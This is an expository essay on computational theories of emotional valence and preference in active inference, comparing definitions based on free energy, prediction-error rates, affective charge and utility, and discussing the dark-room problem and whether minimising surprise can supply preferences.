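They simulated two agents watching a slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. The agents estimated the probability of a payout but did not bet. Both saw 320 outcomes. The probability was 0.5 for the first 100, then switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 outcomes for the next 120. The last 100 outcomes repeated the first 100 in the same order. One agent used a model by Christoph Mathys and colleagues that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. The other assumed the machine never changed, but adjusted its uncertainty according to its valence and mood.

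With valence and mood switched off, the simpler agent settled on a probability of 0.5 and grew more certain of it, even while the machine switched between 0.9 and 0.1. A slightly negative mood (−0.13) was enough for it to follow the machine about as well as the agent that estimated changeability. When Joffily and Coricelli also made it sensitive to its valence, it reacted faster and its estimates came closer to the true probability. Its uncertainty also returned to a steady baseline in the last stage, while the agent that estimated changeability was less stable then than in the first stage, although it saw the same outcomes in both.

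So falling free energy can be a useful signal for learning, and it can partly replace a more complicated model. But the simulation contains no human data, so it provides no evidence that this signal is what people feel. Some of the benefit also comes from the mood constant, which does not respond to events and helps by keeping the agent from becoming too certain.

The dollar also plays no role in the simulation, since swapping "$1" and "nothing" throughout would leave the valence signal unchanged, as with "warm" and "cold" in the tenant's case. Once the agent has learned that the machine rarely pays, a payout raises the agent's surprise and so tends to count as bad.

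As Joffily and Coricelli expected, their simulated agent was more uncertain after hope or fear than after happiness or unhappiness. They ran the simulation 100 times with new outcomes and measured the variance of the agent's belief after each emotion. In the stable stages, the variance averaged 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. In the changeable stage, the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. This agrees with the traditional view that hope and fear involve more uncertainty, but the learning rule may have produced part of the difference. Hope and fear occur when free energy is changing faster and faster, and the rule changes variance exponentially. If one large change doubles the variance and an equal change in the other direction halves it, the average of the two results is 1.25 times the starting value. Large changes can therefore raise the average variance even if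 good and bad ones are equally common.

### Faster or slower than expected

Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, defines valence in nearly the same way, but with prediction error in place of free energy. He argues that valence consists in how prediction errors change, so the theory doesn't need a separate part of the brain to evaluate them. He also identifies emotion with the conscious experience of these changes, but that is an additional hypothesis, because the errors could change in the same way in a system that experienced nothing.

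Constant pain is a problem for any definition of valence based on the rate of change of prediction error. Van de Cruys says that pain always remains unexpected at some level of the brain's predictions, however well a person can foresee it, because damaged tissue violates the body's expectation of being intact. This would explain why the error stays high. But if the error stays constant, its rate of change is zero, and the person's state should be neutral under these definitions.

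A different problem led Van de Cruys to refine the definition. A person walking down the street reduces errors about her movements continuously, and usually feels nothing in particular. He therefore adopted Carver and Scheier's idea of a criterion and applied it to prediction error:

valence = actual rate of error reduction − expected rate.

Walking feels neutral because prediction errors fall about as fast as the walker expects. Van de Cruys still gives a role to the rate at which errors fall, apart from expectations about it. He suggests that steady progress may produce a background feeling of well-being, while short, intense emotions occur when the rate differs from what the person expected.

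The refined definition fits humour well. The set-up of a joke sharply raises error, and the listener expects little progress in reducing it. When she gets the joke, the error falls much faster than she expected, and she laughs. The same explanation applies to babies' delight in peek-a-boo, which ends once they learn that the face always comes back.

The refinement helps less with constant pain. If the sufferer expects her error to fall because injuries usually heal, then constant error is worse than she expected, and her state is bad. However, Van de Cruys thinks that people learn from experience how fast to expect error to fall. She should therefore stop minding the pain once she stops expecting it to ease, but many people who have had the same pain for years still mind it.

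The theory's predictions also depend on which errors the brain compares. If an agent looked away from a leaf blowing in the wind and stared at a blank wall, its prediction error would fall sharply, so the theory implies that it should find the wall very pleasant. Van de Cruys replies that the brain probably tracks progress separately within each domain, so looking at the wall does not count as progress in predicting leaves. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on where the boundaries between domains lie.

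*The feeling of grip* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2017) uses the refined definition to explain why exploration can feel good. A sudden large error need not be unpleasant if error is falling overall, because it can mean there is something to learn. Someone feels good when she finds she can follow a stranger's conversation in her second language, because she is reducing error faster than she expected. A person who has just started to walk on crutches is frustrated because she reaches the positions she expects to reach much more slowly.

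They disagree with Van de Cruys about what has valence, attributing it to the possibilities for action that the environment offers rather than to emotional experiences. Eating an apple appeals to a hungry person until she bites into it and finds it rotten. They use the rate of error reduction only for the valence of the situation as a whole, which people describe when asked how things are going. Something else must therefore explain the apple's appeal, and hunger is the obvious candidate.

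Comparing progress with expectation also changes the predicted valence when progress slows. In the kitchen example, free energy fell by 2 nats and then by 1. Joffily and Coricelli call the last step happiness, because free energy is still falling. If the woman had expected it to keep falling by 2 nats, Kiverstein and colleagues would call the same step disappointment. Experimenters could in principle distinguish the two accounts by slowing people's progress without stopping it.

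A later proposal, affective inference theory, defines valence as the rate of error reduction that a person expects, rather than the actual rate. This explains how someone can feel terror at the sight of a bear before the bear has done anything, or pleasure at the thought of a holiday. It also explains what a feeling is about. A person's fear is about the bear because she takes the bear to be the most likely cause of the change in her expected rate. In a mood, her expected rate has changed but she has identified no particular cause.

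Both affective inference theory and Van de Cruys's definition refer to an expected rate, but they can give opposite results. For example, suppose a student is stuck on a proof when her tutor promises to help. Her error is not falling yet, but she now expects it to fall by 1 nat a minute. Affective inference theory gives her a valence of +1, whereas Van de Cruys's definition, which subtracts the expected rate from the actual rate, gives −1. She might well feel both hope and impatience, so the disagreement may partly be about which feeling "valence" should refer to.

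### Feelings as predictions about the body

Affective inference theory was an attempt to combine the idea that valence comes from changing errors with its main rival, interoceptive inference, whose well-known proponents include Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett. In interoceptive inference, the brain's main job is to regulate the body's essential variables, and a feeling is a prediction about what is causing signals from inside the body. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) calls interoceptive inference the most developed account of affect grounded in self-maintenance.

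This helps explain why feelings are closely tied to the body, and why hunger and suffocation matter more than a misprint. It is less clear how the predictions acquire a positive or negative sign. A brain may predict the same racing heart when a person meets a bear and when she meets someone she is in love with. The prediction regulates her body in both cases, but something else has to make one encounter bad and the other good. A theorist could say that the sign depends on whether the encounter threatens the body's essential variables. That would explain why meeting the bear is bad, but it doesn't obviously explain the pleasure of a sunset or a proof.

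Van de Cruys avoids this difficulty by proposing that errors of any kind produce valence. He treats bodily arousal mostly as a consequence, because rising errors prompt a person to act and her body prepares for the action. But then he has to explain why some errors matter much more than others. He suggests that errors feel more intense the closer they are to action or to the body's automatic responses, and that this may reflect how precise the predictions are.

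The two approaches can also overlap. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* defines valence as a rate of change but needs no generative model or goals. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each variable in a system responds to small changes in the others. Valence is the rate at which the system's internal signals change the logarithm of this table's overall scale. On this definition, a depletion of the body's resources has valence only if something signals it, so blocking the signal removes the valence even if the depletion continues.

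Others think that valence also depends on the self. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, argue that computing prediction errors cannot by itself account for the evaluative quality of emotion, and that valence comes from value judgements that depend on a person's self-concept. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) keeps valence closer to prediction error by making it depend on errors in the agent's model of itself, weighted by their relevance to the agent. Both proposals can explain why an insult hurts more than an unexpected noise. But Jiang and Luo's theory does not derive value from error, because it starts from value judgements.

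### Confidence in one's plans

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) link valence to an agent's confidence in its own way of acting, which they call "subjective fitness". An agent can predict the world accurately and still lack this confidence because it doesn't know what to do.

In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions that the agent considers. The agent gives each policy a score, the expected free energy, *G*:

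G = −(expected utility) − (expected information gain).

The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under *C*, a distribution that represents what the agent prefers. A policy therefore has a low score, which is good, if it is likely to lead to preferred outcomes or to teach the agent something. The agent favours the best policy more strongly when its precision, which here means its confidence in its policies, is higher. Suppose that going left in a maze has a score of 1 and going right has a score of 3. With a precision of 1, the agent gives going left a probability of 0.88. With a precision of 0.2, that probability is only 0.60.

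Hesp and colleagues define affective charge as the term that updates this confidence after a new observation. In the usual equations of active inference, the term is

affective charge = Σ (π₀ − π) × G,

where π₀ is the probability of a policy before the agent takes the new observation into account, π is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all policies. It is the average score of the agent's policies before the observation minus their average score after it. If an observation raises the probability of going left from 0.6 to 0.8, the average score falls from 1.8 to 1.4, so affective charge is +0.4 and confidence rises. If the observation lowers the probability to 0.4, the average rises to 2.2, so affective charge is −0.4 and confidence falls.

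This answers the question about sign, because the divergence between a prediction and an outcome, which is never negative, can either raise or lower confidence.

*Born to act* associates positive affective charge with error reduction that is speeding up. This description resembles the theories based on rate, but the formula gives different results. If every policy has the same score, affective charge is zero no matter how quickly the agent's errors are falling. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves affective charge unchanged, because the changes in probability sum to zero. By itself, the formula therefore assigns no negative valence to discovering that all of one's options are equally terrible.

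The simulated agent has two levels. The lower level perceives the maze, scores the policies and acts. The higher level infers from affective charge whether the agent is in a positive or negative state, and uses this to set the confidence with which the lower level starts its next choice. The agent can therefore begin cautiously after things have gone badly, instead of having to lose confidence again each time. This agent infers its own valence, whereas for Joffily and Coricelli valence exists whether or not the agent represents it.

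Hesp and colleagues tested the agent in a T-maze, a maze with two arms. The agent first had to learn which context it was in, and then the researchers reversed it. According to a later summary in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), positive valence led to riskier behaviour as the agent became more confident. When the reward moved, valence became negative and the agent explored more conservatively.

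That is a sensible way for an animal to behave, and it gives valence a role in choosing actions as well as in learning. Hesp and colleagues claim only that the results have "face validity", and propose fitting the model to behaviour and neural responses next. Some researchers interpret bursts of dopamine as changes in this kind of confidence, but *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that it remains unclear which neural mechanisms could carry out the updating.

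The scores depend on the agent's preferences, *C*, so the agent needs preferences before it can be confident that it can satisfy them. Curiosity is the exception, because even an agent indifferent between all outcomes could gain confidence in a policy that it expected to be informative.

### Better than forecast

Pattisapu and colleagues define valence without a rate of change or a choice among policies. It is the utility of what the agent observes minus the utility that it expected:

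valence = ln P(o|C) − E[ln P(o|C)].

Here *o* is the outcome, *C* is again the distribution that represents the agent's preferences, and E is the average over the agent's forecast of what it will observe. An outcome is good if it is better than the agent expected, bad if it is worse, and neutral if it is as good as expected. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) describes positive valence, defined this way, as reflecting a pessimistic prediction error.

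Pattisapu and colleagues combine valence with arousal, which they define as the entropy of the agent's beliefs about hidden states. They place the agent's state on psychologist James Russell's "circumplex", a diagram in which valence runs from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Negative valence with high arousal is anger, negative valence with low arousal is depression, and positive valence with low arousal is relaxation.

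Pattisapu and colleagues simulated an agent that looks for an object it prefers to see. The agent moves between connected locations and has a 95% chance of seeing the object when both are in the same place. Across five scenarios, they varied whether the object was present and what the agent believed about it at the start.

An agent that knew where the object was stayed calm throughout. An agent with no idea began alert and became calm after finding it. An agent that was confident but wrong began calm, became angry when the object was not in the expected place, grew less alert as it searched, and was relaxed when it found the object. In the other two scenarios, there was no object to find. An agent that allowed for this possibility eventually became calm, while one that was certain the object was somewhere alternated between anger and depression.

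These sequences resemble what people go through when they lose things, and the last pair illustrates well how an inflexible belief can prolong distress. But Pattisapu and colleagues did not compare the sequences with human data, and they acknowledge relying on face validity. The labels are also more specific than the numbers justify. Fear, like anger, is a negative state with high arousal, so the model does not explain why the agent that failed to find the object was angry rather than afraid.

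Like the calm agent that knew where the object was, a person who finds their wallet where they expected it scores close to zero under this definition, even though they wanted the wallet. The definition seems to measure how pleasant or unpleasant news is more than the pleasure of having what one wants.

### The unexpected win

The definitions differ most clearly when an agent is pleasantly surprised. Suppose an agent at a slot machine prefers to win, so *C* gives winning a probability of 0.9, but it forecasts a loss with a probability of 0.9. It has just lost, as it expected, and now it wins. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent has the right beliefs about the causes of what it sees, so its free energy equals its surprise.

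The loss had a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, and the win has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats. On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, valence is the fall in free energy:

0.105 − 2.303 = −2.198.

The win is therefore bad. For Pattisapu and colleagues, what matters is utility. The utility of a win is ln 0.9 = −0.105 and the utility of a loss is ln 0.1 = −2.303. The agent's expected utility is

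0.9 × (−2.303) + 0.1 × (−0.105) = −2.083,

so the valence of the win is −0.105 + 2.083 = +1.98. Another loss would have scored −0.22, which is slightly bad, whereas on Joffily and Coricelli's definition it would have been neutral.

Van de Cruys's refined definition also makes the win bad at first, because error has risen when the agent expected no change. Under affective inference theory, we can't tell whether the win is good or bad until we know how fast the agent now expects its errors to fall. Affective charge is positive if the win makes a policy with a good score more probable, but we can't tell whether it does from the outcome alone.

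Joffily and Coricelli's reply works well for magic tricks and jokes. A trick violates the audience's expectations, and they feel the greatest pleasure when they understand how it was done, so the pleasure comes from the fall in surprise rather than the surprise itself. Van de Cruys adds that some evidence from humans and monkeys suggests the first reaction to a surprise is briefly negative, even when the news is good.

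We can test this reply on the slot machine. Suppose that the agent concludes that the machine has changed, comes to forecast a win with a probability of 0.9, and wins again. Its surprise falls from 2.303 back to 0.105, a valence of +2.198. This exactly cancels the earlier −2.198. The result does not depend on the numbers, because rises and falls always add up in the same way:

total valence = free energy at the start − free energy at the end.

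The agent's free energy started at 0.105 and cannot fall below zero, so the total valence of the episode, from the loss to the last win, can be at most +0.105. The resolution could still dominate the agent's experience if people feel a fast fall in free energy more intensely than a slow rise, but here the rise was also sudden.

A more serious problem is that bad surprises resolve in the same way. If an agent forecasts a win with a probability of 0.9 and loses, its surprise rises from 0.105 to 2.303. If it then learns to expect losses and loses again, its surprise returns to 0.105. This agent has the same sequence of valences as the lucky one, so it should enjoy resolving its surprise at losing just as much. Comparing the rate with an expected rate does not distinguish the two agents either, if they expect the same rates. The resolution of surprise therefore cannot explain why people would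 rather win than lose, although it may explain why they enjoy a good trick.

Joffily and Coricelli's other reply is that an event can violate expectations at one level of the model while fulfilling them at another. If an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, the visit violates expectations about where she is, which is unpleasant at that level. But it also fulfils a higher-level expectation of being close to people one loves, which is pleasant. They explain foreseen harms in the same way. Someone who sees a cyclist about to hit her may predict the collision perfectly at the level of physics, but it still violates her expectation of walking down the street safely.

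For the slot machine, this means adding a higher level that expects to win with a probability of 0.9. At that level, surprise falls from 2.303 for the loss to 0.105 for the win, so valence is +2.198. At the level of the forecast, valence is −2.198. If the two levels count equally, the agent's overall valence is zero. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that felt valence is more closely related to higher levels and felt surprise to lower ones. That would give the right result, which is that the win feels both surprising and good.

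The higher level gives this result only if it keeps expecting to win while the agent keeps losing. If it learned from experience as the forecast does, it would come to expect losses too, and the win would be bad at both levels. An expectation that persists in this way functions as a preference, like the fixed "predictions" in Worley's proposal. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw raised a similar objection, asking whether someone who had been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be an improbable state for her. Van de Cruys replies that she has never stopped expecting to be well fed and to provide for her family. He grants that more work is needed to explain how likely and desired states differ if both are predictions.

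The appeal to levels also makes the theory harder to refute. For any event, a theorist can usually find one expectation that the event fulfilled and another that it violated. Joffily and Coricelli respond that researchers should test the theory together with a particular model of the agent's expectations. This is a good answer if researchers fix the model and the weight of each level before asking people how they feel.

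Pattisapu and colleagues get the intuitive result because their agent prefers winning from the start. This preference determines the sign of the valence, though the forecast also affects its size. If *C* gave winning a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same win would have a valence of +4.14. If *C* gave it 0.1, the valence would be −1.98.

Their definition also has the awkward consequence that an agent's valence averages zero whenever its forecasts are accurate, however rarely it gets what it prefers. If the machine really pays out one time in ten, for example, the average is zero because 0.1 × 1.98 equals 0.9 × 0.22. An agent that is certain to lose is neutral every time it does. Like the definitions based on rate of change, this one cannot represent misery that is constant and fully expected.

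The table lists the definitions that give a rule for the sign of valence, and shows which of them need preferences to start with.

| Definition of valence | Good | Bad | Neutral | The unexpected win | Does it presuppose preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in free energy (Joffily and Coricelli) | Free energy is falling | Free energy is rising | Free energy is constant, at any level | Bad, unless a higher level expected to win | Not for the sign, but the higher-level expectation acts as one |
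| Error reduction compared with the expected rate (Van de Cruys; Kiverstein and colleagues, for the situation as a whole) | Error falls faster than expected | Error falls more slowly than expected, or rises | Error falls at the expected rate | Bad at first | Not for the sign, but some expectations must resist revision |
| Expected rate of error reduction (affective inference theory) | The agent expects error to fall | The agent expects error to rise | The agent expects no change | Depends on what the agent expects next | Not for the sign |
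| Affective charge (Hesp and colleagues) | Confidence in policies rises | Confidence in policies falls | Confidence is unchanged | Depends on the policies | Yes, in the scores of policies, except for the value of information |
| Utility minus expected utility (Pattisapu and colleagues) | The outcome is better than forecast | The outcome is worse than forecast | The outcome is as good as forecast | Good (+1.98) | Yes |

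## Whether minimising surprise can supply preferences

The definitions of valence that make an unexpected win good depend on the agent already preferring to win. Karl Friston, the British neuroscientist who developed the free energy theory, makes the more ambitious claim that a single imperative to avoid surprise covers all adaptive behaviour. If he is right, an animal's preference for eating over starving should follow from that imperative. Critics reply that an animal driven only to avoid surprise would prefer to sit in the dark, where little unexpected happens.

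### The dark room

A dark, silent room changes so little that an agent inside it can soon predict its sensations almost perfectly, and its surprise then stays close to zero. An agent that only minimised surprise should therefore look for such a room and never leave it, but people and most other animals don't do this.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A dark room minimises the entropy of the sensations alone, which he writes H(s). An organism minimises H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations under its model *m*. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment, each moment in the room has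 a surprise of −ln 0.01 = 4.605 nats, however little happens there. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is 0.010 nats. Minimising surprise should therefore make the person leave and the cave animal stay, which is roughly what they do.

This answer works only if the person's model keeps its figure of 0.01. If she learned from experience, she would come to expect darkness after a month in the room and would have no reason to leave. Her original expectation has to resist revision, as the slot-machine player's higher-level expectation of winning did.

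An agent's expectations can explain why it avoids impoverished surroundings without explaining why it explores new ones. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes these two questions. Someone who expects to be in her own living room will leave a dark room to get there, but that expectation gives her no reason to visit a country she has never seen.

A simpler answer is that anyone who stayed in the dark room would get hungry. Sun and Firestone (2020) reject this in *The Dark Room Problem*, quoting the philosopher Colin Klein's point that predicting hunger is different from being motivated by it. Klein predicts that in the room, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that cares only about prediction error has no reason to avoid starving if it predicts that it will starve.

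### False or trivially true

Sun and Firestone grant that Friston's answer explains why an agent would leave a dark room, but they object that the same kind of answer could explain any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, then they dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains behaviour. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves, with nobody there to reward them, are reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" no longer explained anything, because it now applied to whatever a person happened to do. Sun and Firestone think that explaining behaviour by self-prediction has a similar problem. The theory is either false, because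 people don't really have all these predictions about themselves, or trivial, because they have them by definition.

Thornton made a similar point in the 2012 conversation. He imagined four robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Each sees a blob of pink in the corner of its picture. The first expects the colours of solid objects in a stadium, finds pink unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects pictures made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects fine texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Since all four minimise surprise, that principle can't explain why the fourth flees and the second does nothing.

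Friston admits that the argument is tautological and says this is deliberate. Agents that frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, just as the fit survive and the survivors are fit. He claims that the theory also explains how organisms keep to such states, because lowering free energy requires an agent to infer the causes of its sensations. That may explain why animals perceive, but an animal could infer those causes without wanting anything.

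### Preferences as log probabilities

Active inference represents preferences with *C*, a distribution whose log probabilities serve as utilities. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) equates these log probabilities with rewards. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

Theorists often write *G*, the expected free energy of a policy, as the sum of two other terms:

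G = risk + ambiguity = KL[q(o|π) || C] + E[H(o|s)].

Here q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows policy π, and risk is the divergence of this forecast from *C*. Ambiguity is the entropy of the observation given the hidden state, averaged over the states the agent expects. It is high when the agent could learn little from its senses about where it is or what is there. Whyte and colleagues give the example of turning on the light in a dark room, which lowers ambiguity. They also include a term for novelty, which favours observations from which the agent can learn how its world works.

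Consider an animal that can stay in its burrow, where it never finds food, or go foraging, which yields food half the time. It already knows these odds, so novelty plays no part. It can always tell whether it has found food, so ambiguity is zero and the score is just the risk. If *C* gives food a probability of 0.9, then

risk of staying = ln(1/0.1) = 2.303, and

risk of foraging = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

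The animal minimises the score, so it forages. The table gives the results for two other versions of *C*.

| What the animal prefers | Risk of staying | Risk of foraging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, at 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.511 | Forage |
| No food, at 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.511 | Stay |
| Neither (0.5 each) | 0.693 | 0 | Forage |

The burrow, the odds and the rule for choosing are the same in every row, but reversing *C* reverses the choice. The rule therefore cannot be what makes the animal want food. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about laboratory experiments. A person watching dots drift across a screen need not prefer one direction, and her free energy is then lowest when her beliefs fit the dots. Once an agent has preferences, its free energy is lowest when it also gets the observations it prefers.

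The last row is more encouraging for the theory. An animal that values both outcomes equally still goes foraging, because its forecast for foraging is an even split, which matches *C* exactly. In the earlier formula, *G* is minus expected utility minus expected information gain. Both options have an expected utility of −0.693, but foraging also has an expected information gain of 0.693 nats, because the animal finds out whether there was any food. The theory therefore seems to supply a preference for finding things out that does not come from *C*.

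### Whether curiosity follows from free energy

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) use this result to answer Sun and Firestone. They argue that minimising prediction error in the long term, which they equate with minimising expected free energy, leads agents to act curiously and so to leave dark rooms.

In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is. A day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different answers, and a theorist who can choose among them afterwards can fit almost any behaviour. They also describe cases that learning doesn't seem to explain. People replay favourite songs they know by heart, and a dying patient may take the trip she has always wanted, though she has little time left to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not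 explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. Sun and Firestone reply that such things are central to human life, so a theory of the whole mind can't set them aside as rarities.

It is also mathematically unclear whether the information-gain term comes from free energy at all. Parr and Friston describe the usual argument for the term as a *reductio ad absurdum*. Suppose that a creature minimises free energy but does not believe that it will choose policies that minimise free energy in the future. It would infer, and therefore pursue, other policies. It would then not minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption. So it must believe that it will choose policies with the lowest expected free energy.

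This argument assumes that free energy can be extended to the future in only one way. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, deny this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). Ordinary free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and it penalises changes of belief. Extending that penalty to observations the agent has yet to make penalises the expected change in its beliefs, which is its expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues call the resulting quantity the free energy of the future, and an agent that minimises it tries to learn as little as possible.

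Suppose the animal in the burrow has no *C* and uses only its actual forecasts. The accuracy term is zero for both options, because whether there is food determines what the animal will see. Staying would change none of its beliefs, while foraging would change them by 0.693 nats on average. The free energy of the future is therefore 0 for staying and 0.693 for foraging, so the animal stays. The most direct extension of free energy to the future thus leads back to the dark-room problem.

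Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so the authors conclude that information-seeking is built into the definition. Because of this subtraction, expected free energy is usually smaller than the surprise that the agent expects under *C*, whereas ordinary free energy is never smaller than surprise. For the foraging animal that prefers food, the expected surprise is 1.204 nats and the expected free energy is 0.511 nats, and the difference is the expected information gain. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by increasing the expected information gain, without reducing the surprise it expects.

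Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) claims the opposite, that the surprise of a future state is never greater than the expected free energy. His derivation starts from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that such arguments rest on a different quantity, the Gibbs free energy, and that proponents must then explain why an agent should minimise it.

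They propose a replacement that measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. It keeps the information-gain term, and in the burrow example it gives the same scores as expected free energy. It is also easier to justify, since it seems reasonable for an agent to bring what will happen closer to what it wants, but this justification takes the agent's preferences as given.

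Later work has repaired some of the mathematics. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that an agent can plan by minimising ordinary variational free energy and still seek information if its model includes extra "epistemic priors". An earlier paper with the same title (2025) also adds preference priors. These results let one quantity govern both perception and planning, as Friston had hoped. They do not show that an agent without the extra priors would be curious, so curiosity, like hunger, is still something the theorist writes into the model.

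*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) formulates active inference without expected free energy. Kenny's agent treats future states and observations as further hidden variables and infers them together with past hidden states. A single divergence measures how well it infers them all. This divergence is the ordinary free energy for perception, but for action it differs by an entropy term from a version of expected free energy that, Kenny notes, nobody in the active inference literature had used. He presents active inference as separable from the free energy principle, so one could accept that brains plan by predicting without accepting that everything they do minimises free energy.

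### Any reward function can become a prior

Critics often describe the theory's treatment of preference as redescription. An economist or an engineer lists how rewarding each outcome is, and the active inference theorist turns the list into probabilities. The recipe is short. If r(o) is the reward for outcome *o*, then

C(o) = e^r(o) / (the sum of e^r over all outcomes).

A reward of 2.197 for food and zero for no food gives C(food) = 9/10, as for the animal in the first row of the table. A reward of 2.197 for banging its head against a wall would likewise give that outcome a probability of 9/10. For any finite list of outcomes and finite rewards there is a matching *C*, so the theory doesn't rule out any preference.

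Active inference theorists partly accept this. Parr and Friston write that once an organism's model includes all the constraints on its behaviour as prior beliefs, the problem of stating those constraints becomes the problem of specifying the right priors. Whyte and colleagues say that the framework is novel because it is general, rather than because it makes unique predictions.

The translation does have some effect, however, because *C* also determines how the agent weighs its preferences against information. Suppose the animal can choose between a guaranteed meal and a 90% chance of one, and that seeing the outcome would again tell it everything about the hidden state. A pure reward maximiser would take the guaranteed meal, and doubling every reward wouldn't change its choice. With C(food) at 0.9, the animal gambles, because the gamble matches *C* exactly and so has a risk of zero, while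 the guaranteed meal has a risk of 0.105. If both rewards are doubled, C(food) rises to 0.988. The risks are then 0.012 for the guaranteed meal and 0.127 for the gamble, so the animal takes the meal.

Psychologists could look for this pattern in people or animals, and finding it would be evidence for active inference as a theory of choice. It would not show why the animal wanted food, because the same arithmetic applies to whatever outcome *C* favours.

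Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, maintain that the theory is highly testable. Once a researcher has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising prediction error over the long term. That would be impressive, but the initial expectations already contain most of what critics want explained. Seth (2020) values the free energy principle for the testable hypotheses it generates, not for attempts to prove or falsify the principle itself. Sun and Firestone accept that a framework may be neither true nor false. They answer that "reinforcement" wasn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but Skinner's claim that it accounts for everything people do was, and that the same goes for prediction. They add that Skinner at least had a motive for redescribing the mind, because he thought talk of inner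 states was unscientific, and they ask what the motive is for redescribing it in terms of prediction.

### Where the priors come from

The usual answer to the charge of redescription is that evolution and learning fix the priors, so nobody has to choose them. In *A World unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) use the term "adaptive priors" for heritable beliefs that natural selection has shaped. Learned priors supplement them and adjust behaviour to local conditions. The beliefs need not be conscious or expressible in words.

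Their main example is human communication. They propose that people inherit a prior belief that other people's mental states are like their own, and that people communicate to gather evidence for this belief. In support, they cite experiments in which infants pointed something out to an adult and were dissatisfied when the adult ignored them, failed to share their emotion or did not look back and forth between them and the object. An inherited *desire* for shared attention would fit this result just as well as the proposed prior. To show that the prior explains something, researchers would need independent evidence for it. For instance, they could estimate the prior from how people interpret ambiguous faces, then use the estimate to predict how often those people start conversations.

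Natural selection explains why animals don't have the preferences in the second row of the table, just as it explains their inherited set points. But this explanation works equally well if the animal has a reward system or a plain desire for food. It explains the preference by differences in survival and reproduction, and the free energy theory is one way of describing what selection produced.

Friston makes the stronger claim that selection itself minimises free energy. In response to Thornton's robots, he argued that only one of them would have the lowest average free energy in its environment, and that selection or a designer would pick that one. Clark objected that many species live in the same wood, each adapted to it in its own way, and asked which of them was optimal. He added that someone must first decide what task the robots are competing at and over what period to take the average.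 Friston replied that the task is to keep free energy low over time, and that one could rank the woodland animals by the average surprise of their sensations.

This ranking probably would not match the one that selection uses. A creature with a single sense has less to be surprised by than an owl, whichever is more successful. A salmon that dies after spawning may leave more descendants than one that lives on quietly. Clark concludes that Friston's answer to the dark room problem shifts the explanatory burden to how we became creatures like us. He suspects that accidents of evolutionary and cultural history are part of the answer.

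Van de Cruys and colleagues explain learned preferences in terms of precision, the confidence the brain gives to a prediction. On their account, a prediction becomes a goal when its precision is high enough to drive action. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, as when children adopt their parents' expectations. People also tend to take up goals when they are progressing towards them faster than they expected. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than predictions about her stomach.

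This is more informative than "she predicts that she won't eat", because it specifies which quantity should differ between the hunger striker and someone who gives in. It also allows goals to come and go. Van de Cruys and colleagues contrast it with the ordinary explanation that people do charitable things because they want to be charitable, which they consider circular. But the account needs a rule for which predictions gain precision. Repetition is not enough, since a child who has gone to bed hungry every night for a year doesn't acquire hunger as a goal. If the rule is that outcomes the child finds good gain precision more readily, it presupposes the evaluation that the theory is meant to explain. If the rule depends on how quickly she reduces her prediction errors, it doesn't distinguish her from a well-fed child who learns her own situation equally fast.

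### Are desires predictions?

In everyday explanations, a person drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Clark replaces both the desire and the belief with predictions. In his account, her desire for a glass of water is a prediction that she is drinking one, which produces errors until she makes it true. Van de Cruys and colleagues accordingly see goals and desires as not essentially different from beliefs and predictions.

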